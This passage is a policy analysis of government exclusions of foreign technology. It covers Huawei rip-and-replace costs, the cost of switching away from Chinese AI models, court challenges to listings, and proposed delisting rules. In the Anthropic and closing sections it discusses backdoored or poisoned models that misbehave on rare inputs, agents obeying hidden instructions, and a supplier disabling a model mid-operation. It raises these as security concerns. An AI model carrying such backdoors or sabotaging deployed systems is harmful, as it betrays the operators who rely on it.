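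The loan raised each small provider's allocation to 100 percent of its original estimate. Those estimates are now more than four years old, and carriers told the FCC that prices have risen since. Level 3, a large network company that the FCC had turned down for lack of funds, received the remaining money. This covered 29.79 percent of its approved costs, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), so the company must pay the other 70 percent itself.

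Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports that the auction brought in $3.572 billion and that the FCC repaid the loan early. The public still paid for the programme, because the Treasury normally keeps the proceeds of spectrum auctions.

### Why the work ran late

When the FCC approved the applications in July 2022, each recipient had a year to claim its first payment and another year to finish. Full funding arrived in spring 2025, with a new deadline of 8 May 2026. By December 2025, only 13 of the 126 projects were complete. By June 2026, 53 were complete, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The FCC must report to Congress every 180 days, so its next count is due in mid-December 2026.

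Lack of money was only part of the problem. In the latest round of progress reports, 35 percent of recipients had trouble obtaining equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Labour shortages and bad weather each affected about 15 percent, and difficulty getting permits or access to sites affected 11 percent.

The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the order that extended many of the deadlines, shows how one missing part can hold up a whole project:

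- Advantage Cellular was waiting for three pieces of equipment, which its supplier had delayed repeatedly, partly because of a national shortage of memory chips.
- Northern Michigan University needed steel for three towers. Every other supplier it asked offered an even later date.
- Gogo could not run its old and new networks at the same time. It had to switch the whole country over at once, and the software it needed was many months late.
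- Viaero, a Colorado carrier, could not get enough power distribution units because builders of AI data centres were buying them too.
- Pine Telephone began installing a new central router in January 2026 and found that its supplier had specified one that did not work with its network.

The number of completed projects is a poor measure of how much Chinese equipment remains. Advantage and another carrier, Nemont, had removed all their Chinese equipment, but their projects still counted as unfinished because the replacements were not ready. Viaero filed 22 of the 126 applications, so a delay at that one company holds back about a sixth of the total. Viaero has promised to remove its last Huawei equipment by the end of 2026.

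The programme has also needed a lot of administration. By late May 2026 recipients had submitted 57,743 claims, and the FCC had approved an average of about $26,000 per claim received. It judged less than 0.1 percent of payments improper, a good record for a programme of this size, but every invoice had to be checked against a catalogue of expected prices. The approved payments are only 30 percent of the accepted estimates, so the final cost is still unknown.

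### Estimates for Britain and the EU

In July 2020, Oliver Dowden, then Britain's digital secretary, told Parliament the government estimated that the January cap on Huawei's share had already delayed 5G by a year and cost up to £1 billion. Banning new purchases would add another year and up to £500 million, and removing installed equipment by 2027 would add hundreds of millions more. In total, he expected a delay of two to three years and costs of up to £2 billion.

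Dowden did not offer to reimburse the operators. BT had estimated in January 2020 that the cap would cost it £500 million over five years. After the July decision, BT said it could do the extra work for the same amount, which suggests that its first estimate was cautious or that the later deadline helped.

| Estimate | Result | Who produced or paid for it |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2020 | Up to £2 billion; two to three years' delay | The government that imposed the ban |
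| BT, 2020 | £500 million over five years | An operator that used Huawei |
| Oxford Economics, 2019 | 5G investment costs 8 to 29 percent higher in eight countries | Huawei paid for it |
| GSMA, 2019 | €55 billion and 18 months' delay in Europe | The mobile operators' association |
| Strand Consult, 2019 | $3.5 billion in Europe | A consultancy that favours removal |

The two European estimates, neither from a neutral organisation, differ mainly because they measure different things. The GSMA attributed about half of its €55 billion estimate to higher prices after the loss of a major competitor. Strand Consult counted only the cost of replacing fairly recent equipment, because operators would soon have replaced older equipment anyway. Its method is better for estimating what removal adds to normal spending, but it leaves out the effect of weaker competition on later purchases.

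The EU's 2026 draft law has revived the argument. Chinese suppliers provide an estimated 33 to 40 percent of Europe's 5G equipment, according to The Next Web, so binding restrictions would affect far more equipment than the American programme. Xinhua reported in June that the law could cost the Netherlands up to €2.2 billion, or about €120 per resident. That figure may not be comparable with the older ones, because the draft covers much more than telecoms.

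The forecasts of delay are also hard to check, because nobody can observe how British 5G would have developed without the ban. The large American carriers built 5G networks quickly without Huawei, so excluding the company does not by itself make a country's rollout slow. But these carriers earn much more per customer than European operators, so they can more easily pay higher equipment prices.

### What it costs to change a model

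Replacing an AI model involves no towers or steel, but a company may have to pay for several kinds of work.

**Running costs.** AI companies usually charge per token, and charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. Enterprise DNA, a training company that sells AI services, says prices for Chinese open models are 60 to 90 percent lower than for the leading American ones. A customer may save much less, because a cheaper model can use more tokens to do the same job. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost more to run than a small American model on some benchmarks.

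A company that has fine-tuned Qwen cannot transfer the changes to another model, because they are in Qwen's weights. It can reuse its training examples, which are often the expensive part of fine-tuning. Companies that did most of a model's training themselves, as Anysphere did for Composer 2.5, lose the most.

**Testing.** The company has to check accuracy, safety and speed again. It may also have to repeat the tests after each round of changes.

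Werdmuller (2026) argues in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* that switching costs are superficial, since a programmer can connect to a different model and use the same prompt. This fits most of what DoorDash told the House committees, except for the embedded model that could take six months to replace. Software around a model often depends on the exact format of the model's answers or on how the model calls other programs.

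**Lost or gained performance.** If a model fails at a task, a person may have to do it. The expected cost of a task is then

*c* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

where *c* is the cost of one attempt by the model, *s* is its success rate and *h* is the cost of having a person deal with a failure. For valuable work, *h* can be so much larger than *c* that a small difference in success rates matters more than the price of tokens.

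### Airbnb's two models as an example

Airbnb gave the House committees the daily volumes used below, 80,000 exchanges with its assistant and 250,000 summaries. Everything else is an assumption. The prices are 2025 list prices for Moonshot's Kimi K2 ($0.60 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written) and OpenAI's GPT-5 ($1.25 and $10). They stand in for Airbnb's real costs, which would depend on the servers it rents and the size of its Qwen models.

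1. Suppose the assistant reads 3,000 tokens per exchange, the other model reads 4,000 per summary, and each writes 300. Together they read 1.24 billion tokens a day and write 99 million.
2. At the Chinese model's prices, this costs about $990 a day, or $362,000 a year.
3. At the American model's prices, it costs $2,540 a day, or $927,000 a year. The difference is $565,000 a year.
4. Fine-tuning two new models takes $100,000 of computing.
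5. Reviewers check 10,000 answers from each model in two rounds, at $3 an answer. This costs $120,000.
6. Six engineers spend three months on prompts and tools, at $25,000 each per month. This costs $450,000.

Replacing Qwen costs $1.24 million more in the first year than keeping it, including $670,000 of one-off work. If the new assistant resolved one percentage point fewer of its exchanges, human agents would have to handle 800 more a day. If each took $5 of an agent's time, that would add $1.46 million a year, more than all the other added costs in the first year combined.

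| Performance of the new assistant | Extra cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| One point worse | $2.70 million |
| The same | $1.24 million |
| One point better | Saves $0.22 million |

Airbnb could therefore save money by switching to a better model, even at more than twice the price per use. DoorDash's experience suggests that such models exist for some work. Its research lab found that Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 each did better than DoorDash's earlier Anthropic models at a lower cost, according to Quartz (2026). DoorDash thus had an American option for that task, although the finding does not show which of the two was cheaper.

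For comparison, $4.98 billion spread over the roughly 8,400 sites where the FCC had found Huawei or ZTE equipment is about $590,000 a site. On these assumptions, Airbnb could replace both models for the cost of replacing the equipment at two to five mobile sites. Its revenue in 2024 was about $11 billion.

Smalley reports that the House chairmen expect removing Chinese models later to take years and cost taxpayers billions. If the work cost $1.24 million to $2.7 million per company, between 370 and 810 companies like Airbnb would have to do it for the total to reach $1 billion. That is possible in an economy as large as America's, but taxpayers would pay only if Congress created another fund. Small hospitals and utilities would have the strongest case for such a fund because they have little money for the work. A large company that chose a Chinese model after the committees' warning would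 have a weak claim, and Congress could exclude it with a cut-off date like the one it used for Huawei equipment.

The timing of an exclusion also affects its cost. Telecom equipment can stay in service for a decade, while many companies change AI models within a year. A rule that gave these companies a year's notice would mostly require testing and adjustment they would have done anyway. Strand Consult reasoned the same way about old base stations. An immediate ban would cost more, especially for a company whose product is built on an excluded model.

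### Substitutes for Huawei and for Qwen

When Britain excluded Huawei, its operators had two established suppliers left for most of their masts, Ericsson and Nokia. Governments hoped that Open RAN would bring in others. A base station normally comes from one manufacturer, because the connections between the radio and the computers that process its signals are proprietary. Open RAN standardises those connections so that operators can combine parts from different companies.

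Britain set aside £250 million in 2020 to attract new suppliers. In 2021 it agreed with its operators that open equipment should carry 35 percent of mobile traffic by 2030. Some newcomers have won contracts, including Samsung, which Vodafone chose for part of its British network. But operators have to make parts from different suppliers work together, and many prefer to pay one experienced supplier to do it. Open RAN was meant to reduce dependence on a few manufacturers, but so far most of the work has gone to one of them, Ericsson. In 2023 AT&T gave Ericsson the largest American Open RAN contract, worth up to $14 billion, and dropped Nokia as a supplier of that equipment. Dish built a new national network with Open RAN, but its owner, EchoStar, agreed in 2025 to sell much of its spectrum and began closing the network down.

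The choice of AI models is wider than that of 5G suppliers, but it is poor among powerful models that companies can run themselves, which is where many companies most want a choice. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that four such models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, are all Chinese. The ranking that the House committees consulted came out before Amazon released the weights of its new model Ergo on 1 December 2026.

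Amazon presents Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test it completed 65 percent of tasks, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI. The formula above shows when that is a good bargain. If an attempt by Opus costs $1 and one by Ergo costs 10 cents, their expected costs are equal when a failure costs $4.50 to fix:

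1 + 0.15 × 4.50 = 0.10 + 0.35 × 4.50 = 1.675

An engineer paid $100 an hour works less than three minutes for $4.50. Ergo would save money on tasks where a program can detect a failure and try again, but Opus would be cheaper if an engineer had to fix each failure. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, so Amazon has not fully caught up with Chinese open-weight models.

In late October, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a European alternative with a trillion parameters, about as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2. Its size makes it a more natural replacement for Kimi than for a small Qwen model. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone need a terabyte of memory, so a company needs a powerful server to run them. A business that summarises support calls may need only a small model and gain little from one this large.

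| Substitute | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo | American weights that the user can run; low cost | More failures than the best closed models |
| Large 4 | European weights that the user can run | Needs expensive hardware |
| Closed American model | Highest success rates | The provider can withdraw it and receives the user's text |
| Older American open-weight model | Already tested and widely available | Often weaker than current Chinese models |

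Anysphere's sales pitch for Composer 2 shows why a company may still choose a Chinese base model. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Anysphere said Composer 2 performed comparably to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, though this is the seller's own comparison. A company that hopes to compete with OpenAI may also not want to build its main product on a model it can only rent from OpenAI.

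Low prices for Chinese models may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say that the leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. If so, Beijing is partly subsidising the prices of their hosted services and could stop. Losing the subsidy would matter less to users who download the weights, because they already pay for their own computing, but it could affect them when they want the next version.

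### The industry case for keeping access

The Business Software Alliance, which represents enterprise software companies, urged lawmakers in December 2026 to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that these models benefit companies across the economy, partly by lowering AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

The alliance had made its case more fully in August, when BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, wrote in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) that restricting open models would raise costs and reduce competition. She argued that companies could no longer match a cheap model to a simple task, that more of them would depend on a single provider, and that security teams would lose models they can inspect and run on their own machines. She asked agencies to judge products on performance, security and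 fitness for purpose, and to hold organisations responsible for how they use a model, not for how its developer released it.

Espinel's article defends open weights in general and does not mention China. A government could accept nearly all of it and still exclude Chinese developers, as long as good open-weight models were available from elsewhere. But most of the strongest ones are Chinese, so a ban by origin would currently affect many users in much the same way as the restriction she opposes. She also asks for neutral purchasing, which conflicts with the DHS order rejecting products built on DeepSeek however well they perform. Her request for government guidance on checking a model's provenance and integrity, however, is close to what the House chairmen recommend.

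Many of BSA's members sell software that uses these models, so they have a commercial interest in the debate, as do other participants. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business model helps predict its position. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control, while Nvidia sells the chips that every model needs. Nvidia joined more than 25 other companies in an alliance to support open development. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter against prohibiting open weights, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

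The evidence on savings has a similar weakness. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which two-thirds of organisations thought open models were cheaper to deploy than proprietary ones. Meta, which was giving away its own Llama models at the time, paid for the study. The survey also measured what organisations believed rather than what they spent. Usage data is somewhat better evidence that customers see a saving. According to CNBC figures cited by Enterprise DNA, Chinese models handled more than 30 percent of business tokens on American developer platforms every week from February to early July 2026, peaking at 46 percent. These platforms make it easy to switch to a cheaper model, so they probably attract the customers who care most about price. The share across all American companies may be much lower.

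BSA's argument about cost is most persuasive for small firms with simple tasks, which gain from cheap models and cannot easily pay for repeated testing. It is weaker for a company like Airbnb, which could change models for a tiny fraction of its revenue. The argument about dependence applies to both kinds of company, since any customer of a closed model can lose access at short notice, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Ergo and Large 4 partly address that concern without a Chinese supplier. If they prove good enough in daily use, a ban on Chinese models will cost American companies much less than it would have in the summer of 2026.

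## Appeals, removal from the list and retaliation

A company that a government excludes usually wants a warning before the decision, the reasons and evidence behind it, a chance to respond, and a way to have the exclusion lifted. How much of this it gets depends on who excluded it and under which law.

### What courts have asked governments to show

American courts have required the least evidence of wrongdoing when Congress itself names the company. In March 2019 Huawei sued over the law that stopped federal agencies from buying its equipment, arguing that it was a bill of attainder, an act that punishes a named party without trial, which the Constitution forbids. A federal judge in Texas rejected the claim in February 2020. He held that Congress was protecting government networks, not punishing Huawei, so the government did not have to prove that Huawei had done anything wrong. The Russian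 antivirus company Kaspersky had lost a similar case in 2018. DeepSeek, which Congress named in section 1532, would probably lose such a case too.

An agency has to explain its decisions more fully. The FCC notified Huawei that it proposed to bar federal subsidies for Huawei equipment, and took the company's comments before finalizing the decision. In June 2021 an appeals court upheld the FCC's rule and deferred to its judgement about threats to networks. The FCC did not have to show that Huawei had spied on anyone.

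Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, did better because the Pentagon had to show specific facts about the company. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, which would have forced American investors to sell its shares. It based the listing mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. A judge in Washington suspended the listing in March. He noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award, including the head of an infant formula company. Two months later, the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

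A newer version of that list matters to AI developers because a listed company falls within section 1532's wider definition. The Pentagon added dozens of companies in June 2026, some of them in AI, according to Cleary's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Three rulings in August 2026 set out what the Pentagon has to show.

WuXi AppTec, a drug research company, won an injunction because all three of the Pentagon's reasons for listing it were factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The judge compared the listing to a scarlet letter (*Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026).

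The drone maker DJI had less success. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) accepted a finding that DJI receives help from China's military planning apparatus. The evidence was a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 technology centres, and that such centres receive subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that the article did not show it had taken the benefits, but the court thought it reasonable to infer that it had.

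The Pentagon had also found that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but had blacked out all of its explanation except the heading. The lower court had pieced together a justification from other parts of the file. The appeals court said judges may uphold a decision only on the agency's own reasons, and told the lower court that it could read the classified version. The appeals court did not decide whether DJI's lawyers may see any of that version.

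Four days later, Judge Garcia (2026) held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply *before* listing it. The Pentagon can postpone this only if it explains specifically how a warning would harm security. It had argued that companies might hide their ownership if warned, but Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, was already on the list and knew the Pentagon was watching it.

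DJI had made the same complaint and lost, because its lawyers argued only that the listing had shut it out of its business, when it still leads the world market. Hesai's complaint succeeded because its lawyers argued that the company had lost the right to compete for government contracts. Even so, Hesai stayed on the list while the Pentagon repeated the procedure, and by then the Pentagon had already relisted both companies for 2026.

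A developer that publishes weights from Beijing may have fewer rights than Hesai, which has an American subsidiary. American courts have generally denied constitutional due process to foreign organisations with no property or presence in the United States. A developer with neither would have only the rights that a statute gives it.

European courts have mostly deferred to security services too. In Sweden, the regulator barred Huawei from new 5G networks in October 2020, and courts upheld the decision in 2021 and 2022. The courts thought the Security Police and the armed forces were best placed to judge the threat, so they relied on them and did not require proof of sabotage. Huawei also began arbitration against Sweden under an investment treaty in January 2022, while the court case was continuing. In France, the operators SFR and Bouygues challenged the law that requires a permit for 5G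 equipment. The Constitutional Council upheld the law in February 2021 and rejected their argument that the state should bear the costs.

The Estonian case may lead to a stricter standard if the EU's judges adopt Advocate General Ćapeta's test, which requires a government to consider what the equipment does as well as who made it. A government that applied her test to AI would have to distinguish a model that summarises manuals from one that controls a power station, even if both came from Alibaba.

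An operator, Elisa, brought the Estonian case, and operators also sued in France. Challenges by a supplier's customers would matter even more for AI, because a developer that gives its weights away loses little revenue when a foreign government bans them and so has little reason to sue. The companies that built products on the model lose more, and a fair procedure would let them challenge the decision too.

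### The order against Acronis

Since 2018 American agencies have had a procedure for removing a software product without a new act of Congress. DHS used it against DeepSeek, and in late October 2026 against Acronis, a Swiss company that makes backup and security software, as Federal News Network's *DHS bans Swiss cyber firm from federal systems* (2026) reports. The procedure has five main steps:

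1. A council of officials from several agencies studies the supplier and recommends exclusion, removal or both.
2. The council tells the supplier what it recommends and, as far as security allows, why. The supplier has 30 days to respond.
3. DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for its own systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems.
4. Agencies remove the product. Contractors must check a government website for new orders at least every three months and report any affected product they have supplied or used.
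5. The supplier has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Officials must review each order at least once a year and can withdraw it.

Acronis already faced an order covering intelligence systems when DHS issued a wider one covering civilian agencies, which the law firm Wiley describes in its notice *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies*. Backup software is a concern because it copies a customer's files and usually runs with broad permissions. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny* that officials had been examining the company's Russian ties through several administrations.

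Acronis had tried to cut its ties to Russia. It left the country in early 2022 and later passed to a Swedish buyer, according to CNews' *Бегство из России не помогло* ("Fleeing Russia did not help", 2026). There may be good reasons why this did not help, since a sale need not change who wrote the code or who can still alter it. But a company considering a similar break with China has little reason to go through with an expensive move unless it knows in advance which ties it has to cut.

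### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon used its supply-chain powers against Anthropic, an American AI developer. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

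According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use a wartime production law to force it to comply. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both a 2010 law that protects national security systems and the 2018 law that also supports the orders against Acronis and DeepSeek.

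The government argued that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves a say over its operations. The Pentagon's four-page risk memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during fighting if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. Emil Michael, who wrote it, later said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate case for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier of critical AI creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

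Anthropic replied that its limits were contractual and that it had no technical way to enforce them. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Its chief executive had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to him that the two sides were "very close".

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She read the 2010 law as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards in its own rules. It never explained why milder measures would not work, and Michael had written the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract. The government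 conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation under that law, and in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) it asked whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery. At the hearing in May, one judge called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one and found "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

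The judges disagreed mainly about motive. The 2018 law lists sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, extracting data, and attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as simply to operate or control skilfully. On that reading, a supplier's actions can make it a risk whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and warned that the majority's definition covers any contractor willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds too restrictive.

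The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. The designation upheld in Washington supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

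The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. During the litigation, it dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, which is close to the argument about downloaded copies of Qwen. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model before using it and had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. Her conclusion was fair on the evidence before her, but it probably overestimates the tests, since a test of expected military tasks could easily miss harmful behavior that only a rare input triggers.

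The fear of poisoning is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, so the only difference was how much it trusted the supplier. To justify distrusting DeepSeek, the government can cite Chinese law and the fraudulent accounts described in the September advisory, whereas its case against Anthropic relied largely on a contract dispute and the company's public statements about it.

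The Pentagon was always free to stop buying Claude, but the designation also keeps Claude out of products that contractors supply. A customer that distrusts a component may reasonably want that, but a contract clause could do much of this without declaring the company a security risk. Using the security label for an open dispute also gives suppliers a reason to keep quiet about what their models cannot safely do, and it may make other governments more sceptical when Washington applies the label to a Chinese company.

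### China's responses

China has its own exclusions. It blocks ChatGPT, and its 2023 rules on generative AI allow the internet regulator to have non-compliant foreign services cut off. The Ministry of State Security has warned officials against putting sensitive material into AI tools. In May 2023 the regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, citing serious but unspecified security risks. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Beijing had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms.

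A Chinese ban on American models would be weak retaliation, because their developers sell very little in China. OpenAI cut off access from China in 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in 2025. The Chinese government is more likely to pressure other industries, as it did after some of the 5G exclusions.

After Sweden barred Huawei, Ericsson's share of a large China Mobile 5G contract fell to about 2 percent in 2021, from about 11 percent in the previous round. Ericsson's chief executive had lobbied against the Swedish ban, partly because he feared this kind of loss. In 2020, China imposed tariffs of about 80 percent on Australian barley and up to about 200 percent on Australian wine. The more immediate cause was probably Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, which came shortly before the tariffs, whereas Australia had banned Huawei almost two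 years earlier. But China's embassy included the Huawei ban in a list of 14 grievances.

The threat of retaliation can deter governments even without tariffs. EU governments dropped the power to list whole countries because they feared retaliation. Companies are also at risk because a 2021 Chinese law lets Chinese firms sue those that carry out foreign sanctions against them. Alibaba could sue the Shanghai subsidiary of a multinational that dropped its Qwen models on US orders.

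Beijing could also withhold its own best models. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing for the sale of TikTok, China began requiring export licences for recommendation algorithms and some interactive AI technology. The Jamestown Foundation wrote in 2026 that Beijing was signalling tiered rules for open-weight models, which would presumably restrict the most capable ones first. Such rules would stop users from getting the next version. An American company that relied on Chinese updates would face much the same problem as under an American ban, but would have no court to appeal to.

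### Rules for getting off the list

The Pentagon must revise its list of Chinese military companies at least once a year until the end of 2030, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). These revisions have not given DJI a clear way off the list. DJI asked for removal after its first listing in October 2022, but the Pentagon refused and relisted it in 2024, 2025 and 2026, giving new reasons in the latest list. If the reasons can change each year, a company cannot know what it must fix to be removed.

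A regime for AI models could avoid this by giving each reason for exclusion an expiry date and a removal test. The periods below are suggestions.

| Reason for exclusion | Review or expiry | What should end the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile state can obtain data from the hosted service | Every two years, or when the owner or host changes | An independent host that the state cannot compel, and checks on where data goes |
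| Ownership or home state | Every two years, or on a sale | A new owner, and proof that people in the old home state can no longer alter releases |
| A measured weakness | At the next version, or after a year | The new version passes the same test in an independent laboratory |
| A reproduced backdoor | No expiry for that file | For later versions, an explanation of how it got in and outside checks on training |
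| Deliberate sabotage by the developer | Every three years | New control of the company and outside supervision of its releases |

South Korea came close to the first row when it let downloads of the DeepSeek app resume after the company changed its practices.

An expiry date mainly keeps an exclusion from continuing just because nobody has reviewed it. A government could renew the exclusion by showing that the original reason still holds, without finding anything new, so an adversary could not rely on waiting for it to expire.

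Classified claims need a different safeguard. American judges can read secret evidence without the company present, but they hear only the government's explanation of it. Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who argue for the excluded party but generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with it. For a claim about a model, the advocate would need engineers with the same clearance, the exact model file and enough computing power to repeat the test. The engineers could publish a grade on the scale of evidence without revealing the source, and they should not work for the agency that made the claim or for a competitor of the developer. The official who negotiates with a supplier should not also write its risk assessment, as the official negotiating with Anthropic did.

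### Models that change faster than cases

| Case | Suit to ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, 2021 | 6 weeks | Temporary suspension of the listing |
| Anthropic in Washington, 2026 | 6½ months, on an accelerated schedule | Designation upheld |
| Huawei against the United States, 2019–20 | 11 months | Law upheld |
| DJI, 2024–26 | 22 months | Partly sent back to the lower court |
| Hesai, 2024–26 | 27 months | New procedure ordered; listing stays |

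Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. A lawsuit over K2.5 that moved as fast as Anthropic's would have ended after K3 came out. The court would have ruled on a model that many customers no longer used, and its findings about K2.5's weaknesses might not have applied to K3.

Judges can issue a temporary order quickly enough, but only if the company seems likely to win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. For technical disputes, a standing panel of engineers would be faster. The developer or a company that uses the model could submit a new version, and the panel would have 30 days to repeat the test that the old version failed.

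The rule also has to specify a new version's status during those 30 days. If it starts with a clean record, a developer can escape any exclusion by changing a few weights and calling the result an update. But a developer gains nothing by fixing the fault if the new version inherits the exclusion indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to carry the exclusion over until the panel decides, and to let it lapse if the panel misses its deadline, except for uses in which one failure could be catastrophic. The panel would also have to limit how often a developer can apply, or applications for minor releases would overwhelm it.

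A month is enough to check whether an agent still obeys hidden instructions, or whether the code a model writes for a Uyghur website still has more flaws than its other code. But current methods can't show that a model has no backdoor, even in a year. A government that excludes a model because it fears an undiscovered backdoor should therefore state that it distrusts the supplier, and base the test for removal from the list on the supplier's ownership and control.
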